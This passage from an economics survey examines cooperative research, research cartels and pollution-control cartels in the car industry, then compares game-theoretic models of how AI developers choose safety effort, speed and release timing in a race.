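Both firms have to share their results to leave the low level. If A gives its results to B and raises B's *k* to 9, but B gives nothing back, both stay near the low level and invest about 1.1. A still gains slightly, because B does a little more research, which raises A's return. Sharing is therefore easy to agree on in this model, but only because the firms do not compete for customers.

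The model also assumes that a rival's results never replace the firm's own work. If each unit of rival research instead lowers the return on a unit of the firm's own research by 0.1, because the rival has already found some of what the firm would have found, *k* has to exceed about 10.7 before the low equilibrium disappears. Anyone who expects shared results to move an industry out of the low equilibrium therefore needs evidence on how much of each firm's work those results would make unnecessary.

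### Choosing budgets together

Firms that choose one common budget can't get stuck at 1, because every small joint increase raises both firms' profits until the budget reaches 9.9, the level that maximises their joint profit.

The agreement is hard to keep because a firm that secretly cuts its investment to 7.6 earns about 28.8 that round instead of 26, while its rival earns 18.5. If the rival finds out and permanently returns to the high equilibrium of 6, cheating pays only for a firm that values a dollar next round at less than about 26 cents today.

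Leahy and Neary (1997), in *Public Policy Towards R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, studied joint budgets in a general model with any number of identical firms. They found that choosing research jointly is always profitable for the firms, so policies to encourage it are likely to be redundant. Anyone who claims that an industry is stuck, and that deciding together would make every firm much richer, should therefore explain what prevents the firms from doing so. The obstacle might be competition law, budgets that nobody can verify, or distrust among managers. If there is no obstacle, the gains may not exist.

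### Paying for one laboratory

Suppose both firms have been running the same research programme, and a joint laboratory can run it once for both. A programme of size *X* then costs *X*²/2 in total and gives each firm the benefit it got when both invested *X*. This is the most favourable case, since real firms duplicate only part of each other's work.

If the firms split the cost equally and choose the programme's size together, they set it at about 18.8 and each earns about 72. If each firm decides for itself how much to contribute, the programme shrinks to about 9.9, because a firm stops contributing once further research costs more than it is worth to that firm alone.

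Contributions then total about 49, and any split of that total between the firms is an equilibrium. For example, one firm may pay everything and earn 26 while the other pays nothing and earns 75. If one firm puts in 10 more, the other puts in 10 less, so contributions to a joint laboratory are strategic substitutes, whereas the firms' research efforts were strategic complements when they ran separate laboratories.

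| Arrangement in the worked model | Size of each research programme | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets | 1 or 6 | 0.5 or 18 |
| Shared results (*k* = 9), separate budgets | 7.0 | 24 |
| Joint budgets | 9.9 | 26 |
| Joint laboratory, voluntary contributions | 9.9, run once | 51 on average |
| Joint laboratory, agreed contributions | 18.8, run once | 72 |

Firms can run a joint laboratory alongside their own. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two competitors that do joint and separate research at the same time. In the model, each kind makes the other more worthwhile, and joint research makes up between 20% and 80% of the total. This share rises with spillovers and with how much the partners tell each other.

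### A model in which sharing lowers research

Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, reached a less favourable conclusion about sharing. In their model, firms do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. When members of a joint venture share results but set their own research budgets, technical progress is slower and prices are higher than when firms work separately. If the members also set their budgets together, consumers and firms gain more in total than under any other arrangement in the model when firms compete in quantities, and in most cases when they compete in prices.

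*Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2006) turns a two-firm version into a teaching game. The price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 25 to make before research. A firm's research lowers this cost by the square root of the amount it invests. When the firms share all their research, each firm's unit cost falls by the square root of their combined investment.

| | Research per firm | Reduction in unit cost | Profit per firm | Total gain to firms and consumers |
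|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 18.4 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 128.6 |
| Joint budgets only | 3.5 | 1.9 | 28.1 | 119.5 |
| Shared results only | 1.8 | 1.9 | 29.9 | 123.1 |
| Joint budgets and shared results | 9.2 | 4.3 | 32.1 | 146.9 |

Without cooperation, much of a firm's reward for research comes from taking sales from its rival. Sharing results removes that reward, because the rival's costs fall just as far. It also lets each firm wait for the other to pay for the research. If firms set budgets jointly but don't share results, they also do less research, because they stop spending money to take each other's customers.

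When firms do both, each spends half as much as it did without cooperation, yet unit costs still fall by 4.3 because the two budgets now pay for one set of results that both firms can use. A survey of research spending would record a 50% cut even though the firms made as much progress as before. The same could happen with safety research, so spending figures from before and after a pooling agreement are not comparable without data on what the research achieved.

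Students at the University of Amsterdam who played the game invested 13.3 on average without cooperation, 11.6 with joint budgets, 6.9 with shared results and 18.4 with both. All four averages differed significantly from the predictions, but sharing results alone still led to the least research. Students with both forms of cooperation also chose lower output than the model predicts. Goeree and Hinloopen warn that firms that meet to plan research may also start to restrict output, which raises prices.

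Sharing raises research in the worked model because a rival's findings are assumed to make the firm's own research more productive. It lowers research in this model because those findings are assumed to replace part of the firm's own research and then help the rival compete. A method for testing AI models that improves as more developers contribute cases is closer to the worked model, while a finished filter that any developer can install is closer to this one.

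### Whether partners should do equal amounts

In the cases so far, the partners have always invested equal amounts. Leahy and Neary (2005), in *Symmetric research joint ventures*, worked out when equal investment is best for them. They call two firms' research efforts cooperative substitutes if more research by one firm reduces how much the other's research adds to total industry profit, and cooperative complements otherwise. Strategic substitutes and complements depend on each firm's own profit instead. The two classifications always match for two identical firms at equal levels of research, but they can differ for three or more firms, because one firm's research may change how much a second firm's research is worth to a third.

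Equal shares are best if total profit would fall both when every firm does slightly more research and when research moves from one firm to another. The first change raises total profit if the firms' efforts are strong enough cooperative complements, and the second raises it if they are strong enough cooperative substitutes. In the worked model, the efforts are cooperative complements, but neither change raises total profit at equal budgets of 9.9, so equal budgets are the best plan.

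D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model of cost-reducing research can give the opposite result. Efforts are both strategic and cooperative substitutes when the spillover β is below one half. Research costs γ*x*²/2, and *b* is how steeply the price falls as output rises. If γ is below 2(1 − β)²/*b*, partners earn most by giving one firm more of the research than the other. They would then need a way to compensate the firm that does less, since its production costs stay higher. Leahy and Neary note that without such payments, a firm would be unlikely to accept a plan that leaves it worse off than an identical rival.

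Competition can produce unequal research too. Rabah Amir and John Wooders showed in 1998 that an equilibrium with equal research may be unstable, in which case they expect firms to end up at different levels. *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels* (Amir, Garcia and colleagues, 2011) reports that this happens in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model when γ is below 2(2 − β)(1 − β)/3*b*. There are then two stable equilibria, and in each a different firm eliminates its production cost.

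Suppose the price is 10 minus total output, each unit costs 4 to make before research, nothing spills over and γ is 1.2. A firm's best response is then 8.57 − 1.43*y*, up to a maximum of 4, which reduces its production cost to zero. Both firms investing 3.53 is an equilibrium. But if one raises its investment to 3.6, the other's best response is 3.43. The first then responds with 3.67, and so on until one invests 4 and the other 2.86. This industry would have a leader and a laggard, and helping the laggard catch up would lead the other firm to cut back.

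Stephen Salant and Greg Shaffer argued in 1999 that identical partners should usually do unequal amounts of research, and that much of the literature had overlooked this. Leahy and Neary accept their calculations but disagree that this is usually the case. In the example above, competing firms settle at equal levels if γ is above 1.33, and partners prefer equal shares if it is above 2. Joint planning therefore makes equal research levels unequal only when γ is between those two values, and the range narrows as the number of firms grows.

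### When firms cooperate to do less

At an equilibrium, a firm gains nothing from a small increase in its own research, so the increase changes joint profit only through its effect on the other firms. Firms that start to choose together will therefore want more research if one firm's research benefits the others and less if it harms them. Either can happen when the firms' investments are complements. The burglar alarms described earlier are complements, but each household is worse off when its neighbours install one, so the three households would jointly choose to have none.

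Amir and colleagues applied this to cost-reducing research with small spillovers, where one firm's success costs its rival sales. In the last example, with γ set to 2.5 so that equal research is stable, competing firms invest 1.30 each and earn 3.81. If they agreed to do no research, each would earn 4, and if they agreed on a small amount, 0.59 each, they would earn 4.39. Customers lose from both agreements, since the price is 5.14 under competition, 5.61 with jointly chosen research and 6 with none. Firms might still choose the ban over the small amount, because any research at all would break the ban, whereas they can hardly tell whether a rival has slightly exceeded an agreed amount. In this model, such a ban can raise profits only if the spillover is below 0.2.

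Firms can have another reason to restrain safety research. If one firm shows that a safeguard works and costs little, a regulator may require it of every firm. This gives the whole industry an interest in nobody finding out, and two cases from the car industry suggest that this interest can matter.

The US Department of Justice sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that the companies had conspired since 1953 to avoid competing over pollution-control equipment for cars. The carmakers had signed an agreement in 1955 to license their patents to one another without royalties, and the department alleged that they had also agreed to install new equipment only on common dates. One alleged agreement, in 1961, delayed the installation of crankcase fume controls outside California by a year. In another, in 1964, the carmakers allegedly agreed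 to tell California that exhaust controls would not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from independent suppliers, the carmakers fitted their own systems to the 1966 models.

The case ended that October in a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. The decree ended the patent agreement and prohibited the companies from agreeing to delay pollution controls, but they admitted nothing and denied having conspired. Because there was no trial, no court tested the evidence. It is also unclear how much faster the companies would have moved separately, since few customers would have paid extra for cleaner exhaust. The 1964 episode is the most persuasive part of the case, because outside competition was followed by a result the industry had said it could not deliver in time.

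The patent agreement could have slowed research even without a secret understanding about dates, because a company that must give its invention to every rival gains no lead from it. Sharing has this effect in Kamien and colleagues' model.

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for a cartel with Daimler, which paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. The Commission found that between 2009 and 2014 the companies used technical meetings to agree on tank sizes and expected consumption. Each company therefore knew that the others would not clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

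All three companies acknowledged their part and settled, so the evidence is stronger than in the American case. The effect of the talks is disputed. Volkswagen said the companies had never put the content of the talks into practice and customers had suffered no harm, and BMW said the talks had not influenced its products. The Commission did not have to show how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been. It reduced the fines because it had never punished a cartel that concerned only technical development. It also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck.

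In both cases, firms cooperated usefully on technical work but also reached an understanding about how far or how fast to go. A sensible safeguard for an agreement on safety research is to let firms agree on a minimum level of effort, but never on a maximum or a common date.

### Cooperation among AI developers

AI developers already share some results. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit through which they exchange safety information under a voluntary agreement announced in March 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details of how the exchange works are public. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly released models. Each company learned something its own tests might have missed, but only after customers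 had begun using the models.

Developers also contribute to common research funds. The Forum's AI Safety Fund pays for independent research. When the Forum announced the fund in October 2023, it said companies and philanthropists had initially committed more than $10 million. The Alignment Project, led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 the government said the project's funding totaled over £27 million (roughly $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

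These are small amounts for companies of this size. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he expected the company to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. At that rate, £5.6 million is a little over three hours of revenue. Felstead cites a Bloomberg report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple on a pay package worth more than $200 million, over four times the two funds combined.

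Both funds resemble the joint laboratory with voluntary contributions, where each firm has reason to let others pay. That model predicts small contributions, but companies would also contribute little if they preferred to do safety research themselves, and these figures leave out their internal budgets. The funds are probably too small to show whether one donor's money displaces another's.

Competition law may discourage closer cooperation. American courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output almost automatically. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead lists seven forms of safety collaboration, including joint testing, sharing incident reports and pooling computing power. He thinks courts would probably uphold most of them. Uncertainty may still deter developers, especially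 since the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already offers some protection. Courts must judge a research joint venture under the rule of reason, and members that notify the authorities can limit any damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. But the act protects only work under a contract, and it excludes agreements to restrict output. An agreement among developers to pause work on a dangerous model therefore carries much more legal risk than joint research on the danger. If each developer decides alone to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. Obeying a law that requires a pause doesn't break antitrust rules either.

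Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses on safety grounds and supports a draft law that would exempt the exchange of information about serious risks posed by AI models. The car cases are a reason to draft such exceptions carefully, because a delay can protect the public or just save companies money, and the companies know better than the regulator which it does.

None of his seven forms is an agreement on how much each developer will spend on safety. This is a notable gap, because joint budgets are the most direct way to end a coordination failure in the worked model. A published minimum for safety spending would be easier to defend than a confidential agreement on exact amounts, because it leaves every company free to spend more.

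Making contributions compulsory is another way to stop companies from relying on others to fund safety research. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents. He argues that they do too little safety research because much of the cost comes up front and rivals share the benefits. He favours a rule that would lead a few large developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, and would bar each developer from setting up its own. Insurers can fund safety research, spread the results and charge careless customers more.

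Such a mutual insurer would work like a joint laboratory whose members can't refuse to pay. Having a single insurer matters because research funded by one of several competing insurers would also reduce its rivals' claims, so the insurers would face the same free-rider problem as the firms.

The proposal has weaknesses. Insured companies may take less care, and Trout acknowledges that critics have documented insurers that underpriced risks or rewarded box-ticking. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. An insurer also gains from preventing harm only up to its policy limits. If an accident could cost a hundred times those limits, the insurer would value research that prevents it at about a hundredth of what it is worth to everyone affected.

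## Choosing among the models of AI developers' safety effort

The effect of a research pact or a shared insurer on AI developers' safety research would depend partly on how the developers respond to one another. Researchers have modelled those responses since at least 2016, and their models differ on basic points: whether one developer's caution spreads to others, whether greater danger slows a race, and whether a safety requirement reduces risk.

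Many of these disagreements arise because the models let firms choose different things. In some models, firms choose how much safety research to do. In others, they choose how carefully to work, how fast to advance or when to release a product, while safety knowledge stays fixed or grows by itself. A model in which firms choose only their speed can show that they are stuck moving too fast, but not that they are stuck doing too little safety research, because nothing they do changes the amount of research.

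### Early models of caution in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

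Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the trailing team can overtake by choosing a level just below *s* − 0.2, for a payoff of about *s* − 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.5*s*. The trailing team therefore overtakes whenever *s* exceeds 0.4, so the leader can't choose a higher level and still win, and the chance of disaster is at least 60%. With a lead of 0.05, the leader's maximum safety level is 0.1.

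Caution is a strategic complement in this example, because the leader can be more careful and still stay ahead when the trailing team is more careful too. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless present one equilibrium for each set of conditions. More teams and more enmity can increase the danger. More information about capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions.

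Askell, Brundage and Hadfield's 2019 paper lists five conditions that help firms cooperate on safety, though it has no formal model: trust, a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperative rival and a bad outcome if nobody cooperates. Each corresponds to a quantity in the first High/Low table above, where a firm had to be 60% confident that its rival would choose High before doing so itself. If the payoff from going High alone rises from 0 to 1, 50% is enough. If the payoff from staying Low against a High rival rises from 4 to 5, the firm needs 75%. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if that payoff exceeds 6.

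In *Both eyes open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han use an evolutionary model in which companies copy whatever strategy has been earning more. Each company develops AI either safely or unsafely. Unsafe development is faster but may end in a disaster that wipes out the company's winnings. When the risk of disaster is intermediate, there is one equilibrium in which all companies develop safely and another in which all develop unsafely.

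In an illustrative example, two safe companies each expect a payoff of 50. If an unsafe company avoids disaster, it gets 150 against a safe rival, because it wins sooner, and an average of 75 against another unsafe company. A safe company gets 15 against an unsafe rival.

| Probability of disaster | Unsafe against a safe rival (safe earns 50) | Unsafe against an unsafe rival (safe earns 15) | Equilibria |
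|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 37.5 | All unsafe |
| 0.7 | 45 | 22.5 | All safe, all unsafe |
| 0.9 | 15 | 7.5 | All safe |

With these payoffs, safe development is a strategic complement once the risk exceeds about 0.53, but all-safe and all-unsafe are both equilibria only when the risk is between 0.67 and 0.80. Even at 0.7, all-unsafe is the risk-dominant equilibrium, so a population that makes occasional mistakes would spend most of its time there.

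Bova and colleagues mainly study how governments should pay private regulators. If regulators earn money only for catching unsafe companies, they lose the incentive to improve their methods once companies adapt to them. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. This could help move an industry to a state where every company is safe, but companies in the model never choose how much safety research to do.

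### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

Models of the safety–performance tradeoff include safety research directly. Each developer divides its spending between making its system more capable, which improves its chance of winning, and making it safer, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. In 2023, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager computed equilibria for such a model and found that, when developers were alike, more expensive computing power made them safer only if extra resources increased performance faster than safety. They also found that subsidizing a developer only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals could make the race more dangerous.

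A simple contest shows how developers respond to each other in this setting. Two firms put shares *x* and *y* of their budgets into safety and the rest into speed. Each avoids an accident with probability √*x* or √*y*, an accident at either firm destroys a prize of 100, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending on speed. The first firm's expected payoff is then

100 × √*x* × √*y* × (1 − *x*)/(2 − *x* − *y*).

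The cross-derivative of the logarithm of a firm's payoff is 1/(2 − *x* − *y*)², where *x* and *y* are the shares of their budgets that the two firms spend on safety. This is positive, so safety shares are complements. When its rival spends less on speed, a firm is already more likely to win, so it gains less from adding speed. Even so, in the only symmetric equilibrium with any safety spending, each firm puts half its budget into safety and earns 25.

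If one firm commits to 60%, the other moves to about 52%, and the first earns 25.5 and the second 30.5. If the first commits to 80%, the other moves to 60%, and they earn 23.1 and 46.2 respectively. In this example, a modest commitment is therefore worthwhile for the firm that makes it, while a large one mainly helps the rival.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a similar division of resources among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if someone builds it.

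There is also a critical number of firms below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, and above which firms keep racing even though AGI has negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that their effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, plausibly because a firm that stands to gain from AGI will spend part of them on protecting that gain. Restricting computing power when there are few firms could therefore increase the risk, although it would still delay AGI.

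UChicago Harris reports that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more safety, so the interaction between firms favours leadership on safety. A cautious government project can have a similar effect. These results describe how one equilibrium changes with the number of firms and their resources, and they do not depend on an industry having both a low-safety and a high-safety equilibrium.

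### Choosing speed while safety advances by itself

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find two equilibria, but the two firms in their model choose only how fast to advance. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is its starting level plus all its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any time, with a risk that is constant or grows with that firm's distance above the threshold.

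Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(α*A* − β*B*). Since α exceeds β, both firms earn more when their capabilities rise together.

One strategy is always to race. The other, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, depends on the firms' positions. Tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance at its speed. If they are slightly above it, they pause until the threshold reaches them. If they are far above it, they race, because during a long pause they would lose growth and their existing systems would remain dangerous. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides whether and when to wait.

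If the risk above the threshold is a constant rate λ and the discount rate is *r*, tied firms that pace along the threshold forever each earn 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times their initial profit. If they race forever, they each earn 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) times their initial profit. Both prefer pacing when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β), and below that value only racing is an equilibrium. Racing remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows alone gives up its own growth while its rival continues to take profit from it.

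With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs for λ are 0.5 and 1. Racing is the only equilibrium below 0.5, pacing is the only equilibrium above 1, and both are equilibria in between. If λ is 0.9 and *r* is 3, each firm earns 0.400 when both pace and 0.345 when both race, so two firms that race are in a coordination failure.

The result depends on firms being able to react. If firms tied at the threshold each had to commit permanently to either speed *g* or full speed, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas would give these payoffs.

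| | B advances at *g* | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A advances at *g*** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **A races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing can persist in the full model because when a firm pulls ahead, its rival soon starts racing, and the firm loses the benefit of the rival's restraint.

Secrecy weakens this deterrent. Suppose a firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, after a fixed lag. With the numbers above, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a cheating firm to build a lead of about 0.30. The units are arbitrary, but the limit on the lag explains why Fudenberg and Koh favour placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they can shorten the lag by reporting on unreleased models.

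The model treats safety progress as given, but that progress affects whether firms race. If λ is 0.45, racing is the only equilibrium at *g* = 0.5, racing and pacing are both equilibria at *g* = 0.6, and pacing is the only equilibrium at *g* = 0.8. If firms' own safety research raised *g*, more research could therefore make pacing an equilibrium. A modeller would have to add that link, along with each firm's temptation to let the other pay for the research. But when the risk rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* is to 1.

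### Racing for a commercial prize

In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, firms also choose speed, but only once. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research while AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Safety research gets 5% by assumption, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic stake *B*, and one also wins a prize Π. A lab that surpasses human scientists earlier has better odds of winning the prize.

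Each lab weighs the profit it would lose by arriving a month later against the resulting reduction in danger. Under a common rule for all labs, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, which offsets the cost of receiving profits later. A racing lab delays only if the reduction is at least about 8.3%. Of this threshold, 0.25 points cover the same cost of waiting, 0.5 arise because the lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 arise because delay improves its rivals' odds of winning.

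In Gan's model, labs that race put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The best common rule for the labs cuts that share to 0.06%, extends the time to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6%. These figures are not forecasts, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the labs' sensitivity to winning so that racing would produce the 50% share. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

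Gan then raised every lab's safety share to see what a requirement would do.

| Required safety share | Capability research by racing labs | Catastrophe risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% (the maximum) | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The requirement helps, but labs offset part of the benefit by racing faster. In a separate calculation, making safety research 25% more productive would cut risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so risk falls only to 66%. Labs do this because a month's delay removes less risk when development is safer, which makes winning matter relatively more. Gan concludes that the voluntary accord on safety audits that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 could reduce risk without slowing the race.

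A lab that adopts the common rule alone achieves much less. Its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Whether rivals slow down depends on how much a lab keeps if it loses. For small changes, they slow down if the ratio of the prize to the basic stake, Π/*B*, exceeds *N*(*N* − 2), where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up if it is smaller. Restraint is therefore always a complement with two labs. With three labs, it is a complement only if the prize is more than three times the basic stake, and with five, only if it is more than fifteen times.

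This is because a rival's delay raises a lab's chance of winning, which can make further speed more or less valuable. Suppose the prize is three times the stake. With two labs, if a rival's delay raises a lab's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the proportional gain from a little more speed falls by about 14%, so the lab slows down. With five labs, if the delay raises that chance from 20% to 25%, the proportional gain rises by about 7%, so the lab speeds up.

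Gan checked numerically that no lab could do better by leaving the reported equilibria, but this does not rule out other equilibria. The model is therefore better evidence that labs race too fast than that they could settle at either of two speeds.

### Choosing when to release

Release decisions can produce several equilibria because firms learn from one another's products. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release an AI system in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Each system may be unsafe, and if one is, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. Releasing early reveals whether the firm's system is safe, and wins the firm a larger market share if its rival waits. An unsafe system can cause a catastrophe, but the firm pays for only part of the harm and can withdraw the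 product afterwards.

If private tests are more informative than watching a rival's product, a rival's early release makes a firm more eager to release early too. Early releases are then complements, and both firms may release too soon only because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". In other cases, releasing too soon is the only equilibrium, so changing the firms' expectations would not stop it.

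Firms can also wait too long. If tests are poor and the systems are very similar, each firm would rather let the other find out whether the technology is safe. For a given first-mover advantage, firms go from releasing too early to free-riding in this way as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe. Once that probability is high enough, neither firm would release early even if they decided together.

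*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less reassuring about high risk. It identifies a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by it. Suppose a rival will deploy anyway and the expected loss from a shared catastrophe is 50. A firm that also deploys gains a chance at a prize, and that chance is worth 20, so the firm expects −30 instead of −50. If the catastrophe becomes ten times worse, the firm expects −480 if it deploys and −500 if it doesn't, so it still deploys. The shared loss does not affect its choice as long as its own deployment adds nothing to that loss.

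Suitably designed liability can break this logic, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because it makes a firm pay for its own unsafe deployment. Verifying research slows the development phase but can destabilise the final phase, when a firm may try to break away. As in Gan's model, an incentive to race too fast does not by itself show that a slower equilibrium exists.

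### Safety investment in a supply chain

Many AI products combine the work of two companies, such as a developer that trains a language model and a travel agency that turns it into a booking assistant. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer and several competing companies that build on its model. The developer first invests in safety, for example by collecting training data, and then bargains with each company over fees. The companies then add their own safety training and compete for customers. Accidents raise the companies' costs. The developer gains from investing in safety because companies pay higher fees for a safer model.

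If the developer collects *n* units of safety data (counting a baseline of 1), their value to each company is *n*^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data suit a particular task less well. Each company then adds

*k* = max(0, *K* − *n*^ρ),

where *K* is the level of safety at which more data no longer pays. With ρ = 0.5 and *K* = 100, the results are as follows.

| Developer's data, *n* | Value to each company | Company's own addition, *k* | Total |
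|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 3,600 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The two stages' investments are substitutes. Over the first two rows, a company cuts its own safety work by exactly as much as it gains from the developer, so safety does not improve. It improves only once the company has no safety work left to cut. In Tsoy's approximation, companies at the second stage do not respond to one another's safety investment, and the formulas give a single outcome.

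Competition leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because safety reduces a company's costs and helps it take sales from rivals. The developer may invest too little because bargaining gives it only part of the benefit. The companies would then gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately and do not make that payment. This collective action problem arises even though there is only one equilibrium.

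In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level for finished products has no effect if companies already exceed it. A minimum above what they would otherwise choose makes the products safer without reducing the developer's investment, although a very strict one can make the technology unprofitable.

Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari (2025) modelled one developer and a second company that adapts the developer's product. They found that a weak safety standard imposed only on the second company can reduce final safety. Suppose the developer would contribute 60 units of safety and the second company 20, for a total of 80. If a law then requires the finished product to reach 70, the developer may cut its contribution to 40, knowing that the second company must supply the other 30. Safety then falls from 80 to 70. A higher standard, or one that also binds the developer, can avoid this.

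According to Tsoy, the results differ because Laufer and colleagues use a simpler cost function and do not model competition and bargaining directly. In both models, regulation can raise safety. But a regulator cannot assume that a standard is harmless just because it is below current practice. Tsoy's conclusions apply only to everyday errors such as bad advice or offensive output, because the model excludes catastrophic risks.

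### Comparing the models

| Model | What firms choose | Safety research | Interaction | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Precautions in a race | Not separate from caution | Complements in the two-team example | One presented for each case |
| Bova and colleagues | Safe or unsafe development | Not chosen | Complements at high enough risk | Two at intermediate risk |
| Jensen and colleagues | Spending on safety and performance | Chosen | Complements in the simple contest above | One symmetric outcome in that contest |
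| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources for speed and safety | Chosen | Rivals slow when one firm commits to safety | Main results follow one equilibrium |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed at every moment | Progress fixed | Restraint can sustain restraint if rivals see it | One or two, depending on risk |
| Gan | Capability research, once | Share fixed | Depends on the prize and number of labs | One reported, uniqueness unproven |
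| Choi and colleagues | Early or late release | Private testing only | Complements or free-riding | One or several |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | When to invest and deploy | Not the main choice | A rival's race encourages racing | Racing in the "suicide region" |
| Tsoy | Safety investment at two stages | Chosen | Substitutes between stages, none between competitors | One |

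The models differ most sharply on whether greater danger restrains firms. It does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader can lower the risk by slowing down and the other firm can respond, but not in the "suicide region", where a firm expects its rival to bring about the danger anyway. The choice between them therefore depends on how much one developer's restraint would reduce the total risk, and restraint by a developer well behind the leader may reduce it very little.

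Information about rivals increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose their precautions once and a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. It helps sustain restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep watching each other and can punish a rival that speeds up. Transparency throughout development is therefore more promising than a single announcement about who is ahead.

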